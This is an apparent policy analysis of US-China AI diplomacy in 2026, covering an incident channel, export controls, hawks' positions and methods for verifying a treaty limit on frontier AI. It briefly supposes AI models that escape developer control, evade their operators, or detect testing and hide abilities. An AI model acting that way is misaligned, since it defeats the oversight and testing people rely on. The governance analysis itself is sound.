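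Trump's remarks that day also make the guardrails report doubtful. He said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could have rejected global rules and still accepted a few bilateral ones, but the guardrails report is a single story from a financial news site, which is weak evidence that he did.

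Bessent gave the third account on American television the next day. In the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

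The first promise would apply to a drone that chooses its own target, while the second would let a general order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. The second would also change almost nothing, since presumably neither country lets software start a major operation now. Bessent did not say what counts as "major" or how much a person has to do to be "involved".

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower than the 2026 promise, but it is better evidence of an agreement because both governments published it. The evidence for the 2026 promise comes from an interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has no authority over the military. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm a promise about military operations.

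Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His government had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session planned for November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The session was still due a week later. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

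### How the channel compares with the 1972 agreement

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets a higher standard for comparison, because it gave the U.S. and Soviet navies rules as well as a way to communicate.

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One binding text signed by both governments | Two separate announcements |
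| Defined incidents | Yes, such as mock attacks and dangerous manoeuvres | No |
| Forbidden behaviour | Harassment of ships and aircraft | None |
| Notice owed | Three to five days before a dangerous activity | Not stated |
| Named counterparts | Naval attachés in each capital | Not stated |
| Regular review | Every year | One further exchange announced, with no schedule after it |
| How the other side learns of an incident | Its crew is usually there | It may depend on being told |

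Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of its own models. But the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled some of these points in private. A channel announced in September could also reasonably take months to set up, since the 1972 agreement took two rounds of talks seven months apart.

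The navies' crews could see each other's violations, but an AI company could lose control of a model for a day without any foreigner finding out. Even with a well-designed channel, its government would then have to decide whether to admit this to a rival.

Suppose a Chinese model escapes from its developer's control, and American officials might trace it to China and mistake it for a deliberate attack. To use invented numbers, say that mistake would do Beijing 100 units of harm. Admitting the accident would prevent the mistake but do 10 units of harm through embarrassment and revealed secrets. Beijing should therefore report the accident only if it thinks the chance of the mistake is above 10 per cent if it stays silent. The same reasoning applies to an American accident.

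If the model is already spreading through American networks, the chance is probably well above 10 per cent and Beijing should call. The chance is close to zero if engineers stopped the model inside the company, and Beijing will then probably say nothing. The two governments are therefore likely to use the channel to warn each other about accidents that the other side would soon notice anyway. Those warnings could still prevent a war, but neither government would learn much about the other's near misses.

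Washington and Moscow had faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In an agreement signed in September 1971, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement, too, relied on each government to report its own accidents, but it at least described what they had to report.

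In 2021 the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting the 1972 agreement to AI. In *AI and International Stability*, they suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" for military drones and uncrewed ships. If one of these behaves dangerously, the other side may not be able to tell whether a commander ordered it or the software failed. Agreed rules of behaviour could make it less likely that a software failure is mistaken for an order.

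Their proposal kept more of the original than the 2026 channel does, because a drone that flies too close to a ship is as visible as a piloted aircraft. Frontier AI is harder to fit into this model because most of the work takes place inside private companies' data centres, and no one from the other country may be present to see the behaviour that worries governments.

Naval officers ran the 1972 agreement and largely kept it out of politics, whereas Bessent and He Lifeng have led the AI talks alongside their tariff negotiations. This may protect the AI talks when Beijing suspends military contacts over Taiwan, as it did in 2022. But it also ties them to a trade truce that is due to expire in January, after the two presidents extended it by only two months in September.

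## Whether hawks in Washington and Beijing have reason to limit frontier AI

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has offered to hold back a model. The Cold War hawks who accepted limits usually shared a fear with the other side and had something to trade. American writers on China mostly agree that AI poses some dangers to both countries, but they disagree about how to get leverage over Beijing and how to use it.

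### A danger both governments feel

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. It set up a project to help selected organisations protect their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

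Beijing first suspected American hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how this suspicion turned into worry that American firms might build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed.

Both governments also have reason to fear what criminals and terrorists could do with such models. Even Chris McGuire, who doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, accepts this. He led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council and worked on Russian arms control in the first Trump administration. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to make a biological weapon.

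Washington and Moscow had a similar interest in 1968, when they signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which did not require either to give up any warheads. Fear of the rival's models is a weaker basis for agreement, because a government can respond by building better models.

### Whether it takes a crisis

McGuire argues that Chinese leaders have never had the kind of scare that makes arms control seem urgent. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

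The historical record is more mixed than this. Bonin's study gives Eisenhower and Khrushchev a fairly high score for nuclear restraint, though Eisenhower left office in January 1961, before the Cuban missile crisis. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed years of small collisions rather than a single major scare. China also had a nuclear scare in 1969, when Mao's marshals concluded that Soviet leaders intended to attack. Mao turned to Washington for protection instead of negotiating arms limits with Moscow.

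A crisis over AI could also drive the two governments apart. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cancelled military talks when they would have been most useful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University shares the American worry that a government could mistake a software failure for an attack (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*).

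MacCarthy and Schonander say the Mythos announcement was the turning point in getting the two governments to talk. But Mythos was closer to a weapons test than to the Cuban crisis. It showed what one side could do but didn't bring the two close to war, so it gave Beijing a reason to catch up as well as to talk. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, and planned to make it "open-weight", meaning that anyone could download and modify it. The events of 2026 have so far produced something like the 1963 hotline, but no agreement comparable to the test ban.

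### How far China is behind

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measure the gap in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, compare the models' performance.

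| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Performance of the top models | Almost closed |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance of the top models | About 3 per cent |

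These figures can be consistent with each other. If the best American score rises by half a per cent a month, a Chinese model that scores 3 per cent lower is six months behind.

The gap also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. But when UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, tested it on hacking, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Hawks in both capitals care more about hacking than web design. Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead, since as of July Washington let only approved American users access Mythos 5.

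The gap in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is far wider. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that China can make only in small amounts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage of roughly 200 to one. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would still leave it an advantage of about 100 to one.

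Chinese companies have kept up by using chips more efficiently, smuggling them, renting them in other countries and training their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. The newest American rule, which targets renting, took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000.

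The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials think buyers there may pass them on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department is therefore responsible for both tightening the controls and leading the AI talks with China.

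### Four American approaches

McGuire would tighten the controls first. He thinks Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with AI, and will reject any real constraint while it believes it can catch up. He thinks closing the loopholes could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then see American models as a serious threat and might accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. It would also be less likely to cheat, because better American models would help Washington catch it. In the meantime, McGuire would allow talks only about safety.

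Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, also wants tighter controls but would not wait for a wider gap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he proposes a "competition floor", above which the two countries would compete without restraint on models, chips and markets. Below it, they would coordinate on two dangers that Bessent has named: the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI", meaning systems that escape human control. Beall says the Geneva talks of 2024 failed because Washington had no leverage, but the US had by then been restricting chip exports for more than a year.

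His proposal resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which left the two navies free to compete. But a government may be unable to deal with runaway AI without slowing the competition. If tests show that a new model evades its operators, the safe response may be to delay it, and a company that delays loses ground to its Chinese rivals.

MacCarthy and Schonander think American and Chinese experts should regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and that each government should decide for itself what to do, without negotiating with the other. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He would support sharing a technique that made a rival's model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He does not expect either side to trust what the other says,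 but he thinks experts can usually tell from a long discussion whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk.

This approach is the easiest for hawks to accept because they give up almost nothing. It could also calm leaders who assume the worst about the other side, though information does not always reduce fear. An American official who learns that Chinese companies have skipped an important test may conclude that American companies must skip it too to avoid falling behind.

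Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 but now thinks they have failed. He told The Wire China that they had left China only about six months behind. He wants an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which both governments would review new models before release and stop companies from publishing the most powerful ones. He would not give up the controls unilaterally but would consider loosening them to get a deal.

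Most of the others reject that trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington should refuse any exchange of "chips for safety". Sheehan objects that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. This is a good argument against trading chips for a general promise to do more safety work, but a weaker one against trading them for something specific and visible, such as a promise not to publish the most powerful models, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download.

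### Whether a bigger lead would persuade Beijing

McGuire's argument resembles Cooper's about SALT I and the INF Treaty. The INF Treaty partly supports it, but Moscow had rejected a missile freeze while it was behind, and China now refuses nuclear talks for a similar reason. Pressure can make the weaker side want an agreement, but it can also convince that side that any agreement would make its inferiority permanent.

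Suppose Washington offers to freeze its AI lead over China at eight months, and Beijing minds every month of delay equally. If Beijing refuses, it either catches up, with probability q, or falls 24 months behind because of tighter controls. Refusing means an average gap of 24(1 − q) months, so Beijing should accept the freeze if it thinks q is below two-thirds. If failing to catch up would leave it only 12 months behind, it should accept only if it thinks q is below one-third. The threat of tighter controls therefore makes the offer more attractive.

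But McGuire wants to carry out the threat before making the offer. Once China is 24 months behind, a freeze would keep it there, and Beijing would lose little by refusing unless it expected to fall further behind.

Washington could instead offer a common ceiling on how capable models may become. China could then catch up to the ceiling while American companies waited. This would be fairer to Beijing, but American hawks would like it less the bigger America's lead became. A lead in AI is harder to trade away than the Pershing II missiles that Reagan could offer to remove from Europe, because the leader has to stop advancing while its rival catches up.

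Chips would be easier to trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Hawks can reasonably object that China would keep the chips if it later broke its promise. Washington does not seem to have offered them. After the May summit, the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

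Hawks in Beijing also make American chips less useful in negotiations. The Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to Chinese AI companies, but as of May Beijing had held them up. Lee explains that China's leading AI companies want the chips, but its security hawks fear that buying them would make the country dependent on American technology.

### How Beijing sees the talks

Some Chinese commentators regard AI safety talks as another form of containment. Asia Times quotes a July commentary in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which said Washington no longer expected to defeat China in one blow and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. The columnist Chen Xia predicted that the September summit would produce only "toothless risk management clauses", with nothing on the export controls China cared about. He accused Washington of using the talks to write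 global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind, and he expected American policy to become more openly hostile after the November midterm elections. Washington announced its new chip rule within two weeks of the vote, which must have strengthened such suspicions.

Some Chinese strategists also see the Cold War as a warning against arms control. McGuire reports that leading military writers in China describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Beall mentioned in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Both accounts come from Americans who favour pressure on China, so they may exaggerate how common the view is.

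The history only partly supports this view. The Soviet Union survived for almost twenty years after SALT I, and Gorbachev made his concessions partly because he already thought the arms race was ruining the economy. But the belief could matter even if it is wrong, because the INF Treaty depended on a Soviet leader who would give up more than the United States did, and Chinese leaders who regard Gorbachev as a warning are unlikely to do the same.

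The Tsinghua scholars are more open to cooperation. Sun Chenghao thinks distrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much openness about nuclear forces for now. But he suggests extending the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". The scholars' centre has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, so they probably favour such contacts more than most Chinese officials do. Mallaby found that people in China's AI industry often raised safety without prompting. But his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except accelerating.

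Beijing is also building its own forums for AI diplomacy. It has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. These efforts give China more say over international rules and make it less dependent on what Washington offers. But they cannot limit American models, so a Chinese leader who feared those models would still have to negotiate with Washington.

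### Whether the two governments could deliver

Both governments have shown that they can control AI companies when they want to. China already requires developers to register and test many of their models. On 12 June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from all public use. Washington later lifted the restrictions on Fable.

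Open-weight models are harder to control, because no government can recall one that people have already downloaded. Chinese companies release nearly all their models this way, and the Trump administration has encouraged American companies to do so too. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to stop open releases as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Beijing might still restrict the most powerful open models for its own reasons. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby he was not sure how much longer it could keep its models open.

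### Cover at home and its price

Trump's dislike of limits on AI could help him persuade voters to support one. The Business Times reports that Trump wrote on the day of Xi's visit in September that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Cukierman and Tommasi's model suggests that voters should trust him if he accepts a limit, because he is known to dislike limits.

Many politicians, however, are more hawkish than Trump on chips. In April, while his administration was allowing H200 sales, a committee of the Republican-controlled House advanced several bills to strengthen export controls, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their AI chips stay where the government has authorised them. If Trump signed an AI agreement that loosened the controls, some Republicans might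 suspect that he had given up security for a trade deal.

Democrats are also attacking Trump for not being hawkish enough. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips. Their victory in the midterm elections should give them more power to pursue such questions. Nixon and Reagan could count on most Democrats to support agreements with Moscow, but Trump may not have their support for an AI agreement that involves chips.

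The AI industry's interests are divided. Companies that sell chips would gain from looser controls, while those that build models would face stronger Chinese competition. In 2025 protests from industry and American allies helped persuade the Trump administration not to enforce Biden's plan for worldwide chip licences. Mallaby says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would in theory like a safety agreement that included China. But he and other laboratory leaders are wary of Chinese copying and espionage, and if no agreement is possible they would rather stay ahead.

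No president has yet asked the Senate to approve a limit on AI, so we have to infer from the nuclear treaties what concessions senators would likely want in return. The current arrangements with China need no Senate vote and should require few concessions from Trump. But for a binding limit on American models, senators who specialise in defence would probably ask for more military spending outside the agreement, perhaps on cyber defence or autonomous weapons. They might also demand tighter chip controls, which would cost less and already have support in both parties.

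A president could try to win the Senate's support for an AI agreement by tightening chip controls or by spending more on cyber defence, but the choice would affect China's willingness to sign. Moscow signed SALT I even though Nixon was promising Congress a new bomber and submarine. Chip controls, however, are Beijing's main grievance, so tightening them might lose China's consent. Spending on cyber defence would be safer, because it would protect American networks without taking anything from China.

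## Whether a limit on frontier AI could be checked

Before approving an agreement that limits American models, senators would want to know how anyone could tell whether China was complying. That depends on what the agreement limits, because outsiders can see some parts of AI development much better than others.

| What the agreement limits | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
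| Chips | Production, since few companies can make the best ones | Where chips go after sale, especially smuggled ones |
| Data centres | Large sites, from their power lines and heat | Small sites, including many that work together |
| Training runs | Very little without access to the site | The size of the run, the data and the methods |
| Model capabilities | How released models perform | Unreleased models, and abilities that tests miss |
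| Research | Published papers and some hiring | Small experiments and unpublished ideas |
| Uses | Some effects, such as a cyberattack | Who was responsible, and uses with no visible effect |

Chips are the easiest input to frontier AI to track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But it estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, and monitoring new production would not find them.

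They think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A cluster of 1,000 uses roughly as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, which might not stand out at an ordinary factory. An agency that finds a data centre still does not know what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

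Missiles were easier to monitor because they are distinct objects with few civilian uses. In 2023 Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe argued that arms control is least likely when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and a country's armed forces and economy depend heavily on it. Inspectors then have to look closely, and a close look reveals much more than violations.

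AI seems to have both. The largest computing clusters are a partial exception, since few organisations need thousands of top chips working together for months. Most proposals for checking a limit on AI therefore start with these clusters.

### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into four questions. These are whether the country has described its AI work truthfully, whether that work follows the rules, whether its known data centres are also doing work it hasn't described, and whether it has secret data centres. A careful cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so if the chances of detection on the four points are 90, 90, 80 and 30 per cent, the chance of catching that cheat is only 30 per cent.

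They propose six layers of checking, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

The first layer is inside the AI chips. Many chips already have secure boot, a feature that lets them run only approved basic software. That software could keep a signed record of the code and data that produced each model. This would give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but researchers have repeatedly broken such security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Chips with flawed security might need replacing, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

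The second layer is network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with the work the owner had declared. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would require chipmakers to redesign the hardware around the chip. Researchers still need a reliable way to confirm from this traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

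In the third layer, inspectors would rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trusted, then use power readings to check whether that work accounted for nearly everything the chips had done. If one piece in twenty of a long training record were false, rerunning 50 random pieces would expose at least one false piece about 92 per cent of the time. But a skilled cheat might invent records that pass this test, and researchers have no complete defence against that.

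The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could start these soon because they have long experience with all of them. Large AI projects also involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

If each of these three layers had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 66 per cent chance. But a government weakens all three by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely, so in practice they are not independent. Baker and colleagues add that secret projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

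The technical layers would take years to build. Scher and colleagues expect secure features inside chips to need two to five years of development, and perhaps another one or two to fit them to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip could take less than two years to design and test. These timelines hold only if people are doing the work, and in early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no attention. The main grants for chip-attached devices in 2024 totaled $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

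### Using access instead of new technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These inspections could begin immediately if governments let them in.

Hardware could later do some of this remotely. The time a chip takes to answer servers in known places could show roughly where it is. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

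Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the slow link would make a large training run across many groups inefficient. Inspectors could check the link speeds without seeing any of the owner's code.

Scher and Thiergart recommend that intelligence agencies track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. A country can disguise a data centre or train one model across many small sites, but every site needs chips from a short list of suppliers.

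### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would halt it, possibly for decades, under a council that would at first include only the United States and China.

The draft measures training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and bans using more than 10²³ to modify an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site.

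These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the draft would allow.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make secret training too slow. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a secret project that kept 16 of them 40 per cent busy would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, it would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed, which cuts the time to two years.

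A larger hidden cluster, or one with better algorithms, would need less time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The table uses their faster assumptions and shows how long a hidden cluster would take to match what 10²⁴ operations can produce today.

| Hidden cluster | With today's algorithms | After one year of progress | After two years | After three years |
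|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 8 months | 81 days | 27 days |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | 39 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 days | 31 hours | 10 hours |

The draft bans research that would improve algorithms, so the last three columns apply only to the extent that the ban fails.

A country could break the limit much faster at its declared sites. At the same speed per chip, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would need about three and a half hours. A country that expelled AI inspectors could therefore exceed the limit the same day, whereas a battleship took years to build. But one run of 10²⁴ operations would not produce superintelligence, since companies have already trained models with much more computation. A run that gave a country a dangerous lead would take longer, though nobody knows how much.

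A low limit also requires more exact accounting. Suppose inspectors can explain 95 per cent of what 10,000 chips did over 90 days. The unexplained 5 per cent is 45,000 chip-days. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a run of that size would need about 11,700 chip-days, so the gap could hide almost four banned runs. If the limit were 10²⁶, one banned run would need about 1.17 million chip-days, more than the whole site could supply in that time, so the same gap would matter much less.

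The draft is weakest on surprise inspections. Each country would face up to 20 a year, as in the early years of the INF Treaty, but the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. The draft would also need monitoring at TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

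### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside laboratories and AI systems that review researchers' code. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models required the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

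Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a team working in secret would eventually want a bigger cluster. If inspectors monitored all the big clusters, they could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. This would not catch a government with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

Fairly few people matter to this research, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. A ban might stop being useful if AI systems do most of the research, because a government can copy them and they have no colleagues or relatives who might report them. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher is uncertain how easy such a ban would be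 to verify.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspecting AI could carry a greater risk of theft than Soviet inspections of American missiles did. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The draft agreement would give inspectors supervised access to the code and data for medium-sized training runs, both of which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

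Armed forces and intelligence agencies have more to hide, and many of their computers would exceed the 16-chip limit even if they had nothing to do with frontier AI. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might find this unfair. This arrangement would also make a military site the obvious place to hide a banned project, and UN inspectors had a similar problem with Saddam Hussein's palaces.

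Declaring data centres also carries a risk, because a general in either country might reasonably see the register of sites as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that governments could disable chips more easily if they knew where they were, and their draft would permit sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Baker and colleagues reply to the concern about targeting that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

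Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that inspections would solve the problem if they revealed only cheating. Computers may come closer to this than human inspectors can. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", where the inspecting side runs the computers and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the room. A country could have an AI model tested there and release only a pass or fail result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a simpler form of confidential testing with Anthropic.

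The CargoScan X-ray at Votkinsk did a similar job for missiles, but an X-ray machine is easier for both sides to understand than an advanced chip. China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's chips contained no hidden functions.

### How a limit would end

Hawks are likely to care about the terms for leaving, as the Pentagon did with the ABM Treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on these, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice.

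He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

A fixed end date is easy to check but does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but Finke rates it harder to verify because experts do not agree on what would be enough.

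Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement with no end date that a country could leave with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, the country would also have to remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, which they acknowledge goes beyond the earlier treaties they examined. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to give up its chips first, so enforcing this condition would depend on the threat of force.

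### How much checking is enough

The people who propose these methods acknowledge most of the sceptics' objections. Small clusters are hard to find, better algorithms let them do more, and much of the monitoring hardware does not exist yet. By the time it does, dangerous models may need far fewer chips. Detecting a violation may also achieve little, as the United States found when it caught Russia breaking the INF Treaty.

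The best reply is that arms control has never required governments to catch every violation. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, but it still stopped the signatories from testing in the air. A limit on only the largest AI projects might meet the usual American standard of detecting significant violations in time to respond, since a small violation would give a cheater little advantage. The reply is much weaker for a complete halt, because Scher and colleagues believe even one successful secret project would be a catastrophe.

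| | Rules of conduct | Capability threshold | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Do not publish the most powerful models | Test models for dangerous hacking skills before wide use | Stop large training runs and the research behind them |
| What a government must establish | Whether the act happened and who did it | That the tests work and cover the models in use | That nobody is continuing in secret |
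| Access needed | Often none | Models, through secure testing | Chips, factories, data centres and researchers |
| What is ready | Most of what it needs | Basic testing, but not secure enough against a hostile state | Inspections and intelligence, but little of the hardware |
| Easiest way to cheat | Deny responsibility | Hide an ability, or use a second model | Build a secret data centre |

Rules of conduct are easiest to check when the forbidden act is public, such as releasing a model for download. A rule against certain cyberattacks would be harder to check, because the victim has to work out who was responsible.

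A capability threshold targets the danger more directly than a limit on computing, but Finke considers it harder to define and verify. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and Scher notes that nobody can yet reliably determine the most a model can do. Even so, a country can show that one model passed a test much more easily than it can show that it has no other models. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that narrower promises could do without some of the checks.

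A halt would need nearly all the checks at once. Governments could start with inspectors and intelligence agencies, but both countries would have to open chip factories and some military sites before they had reliable technology to limit what the inspectors learned.
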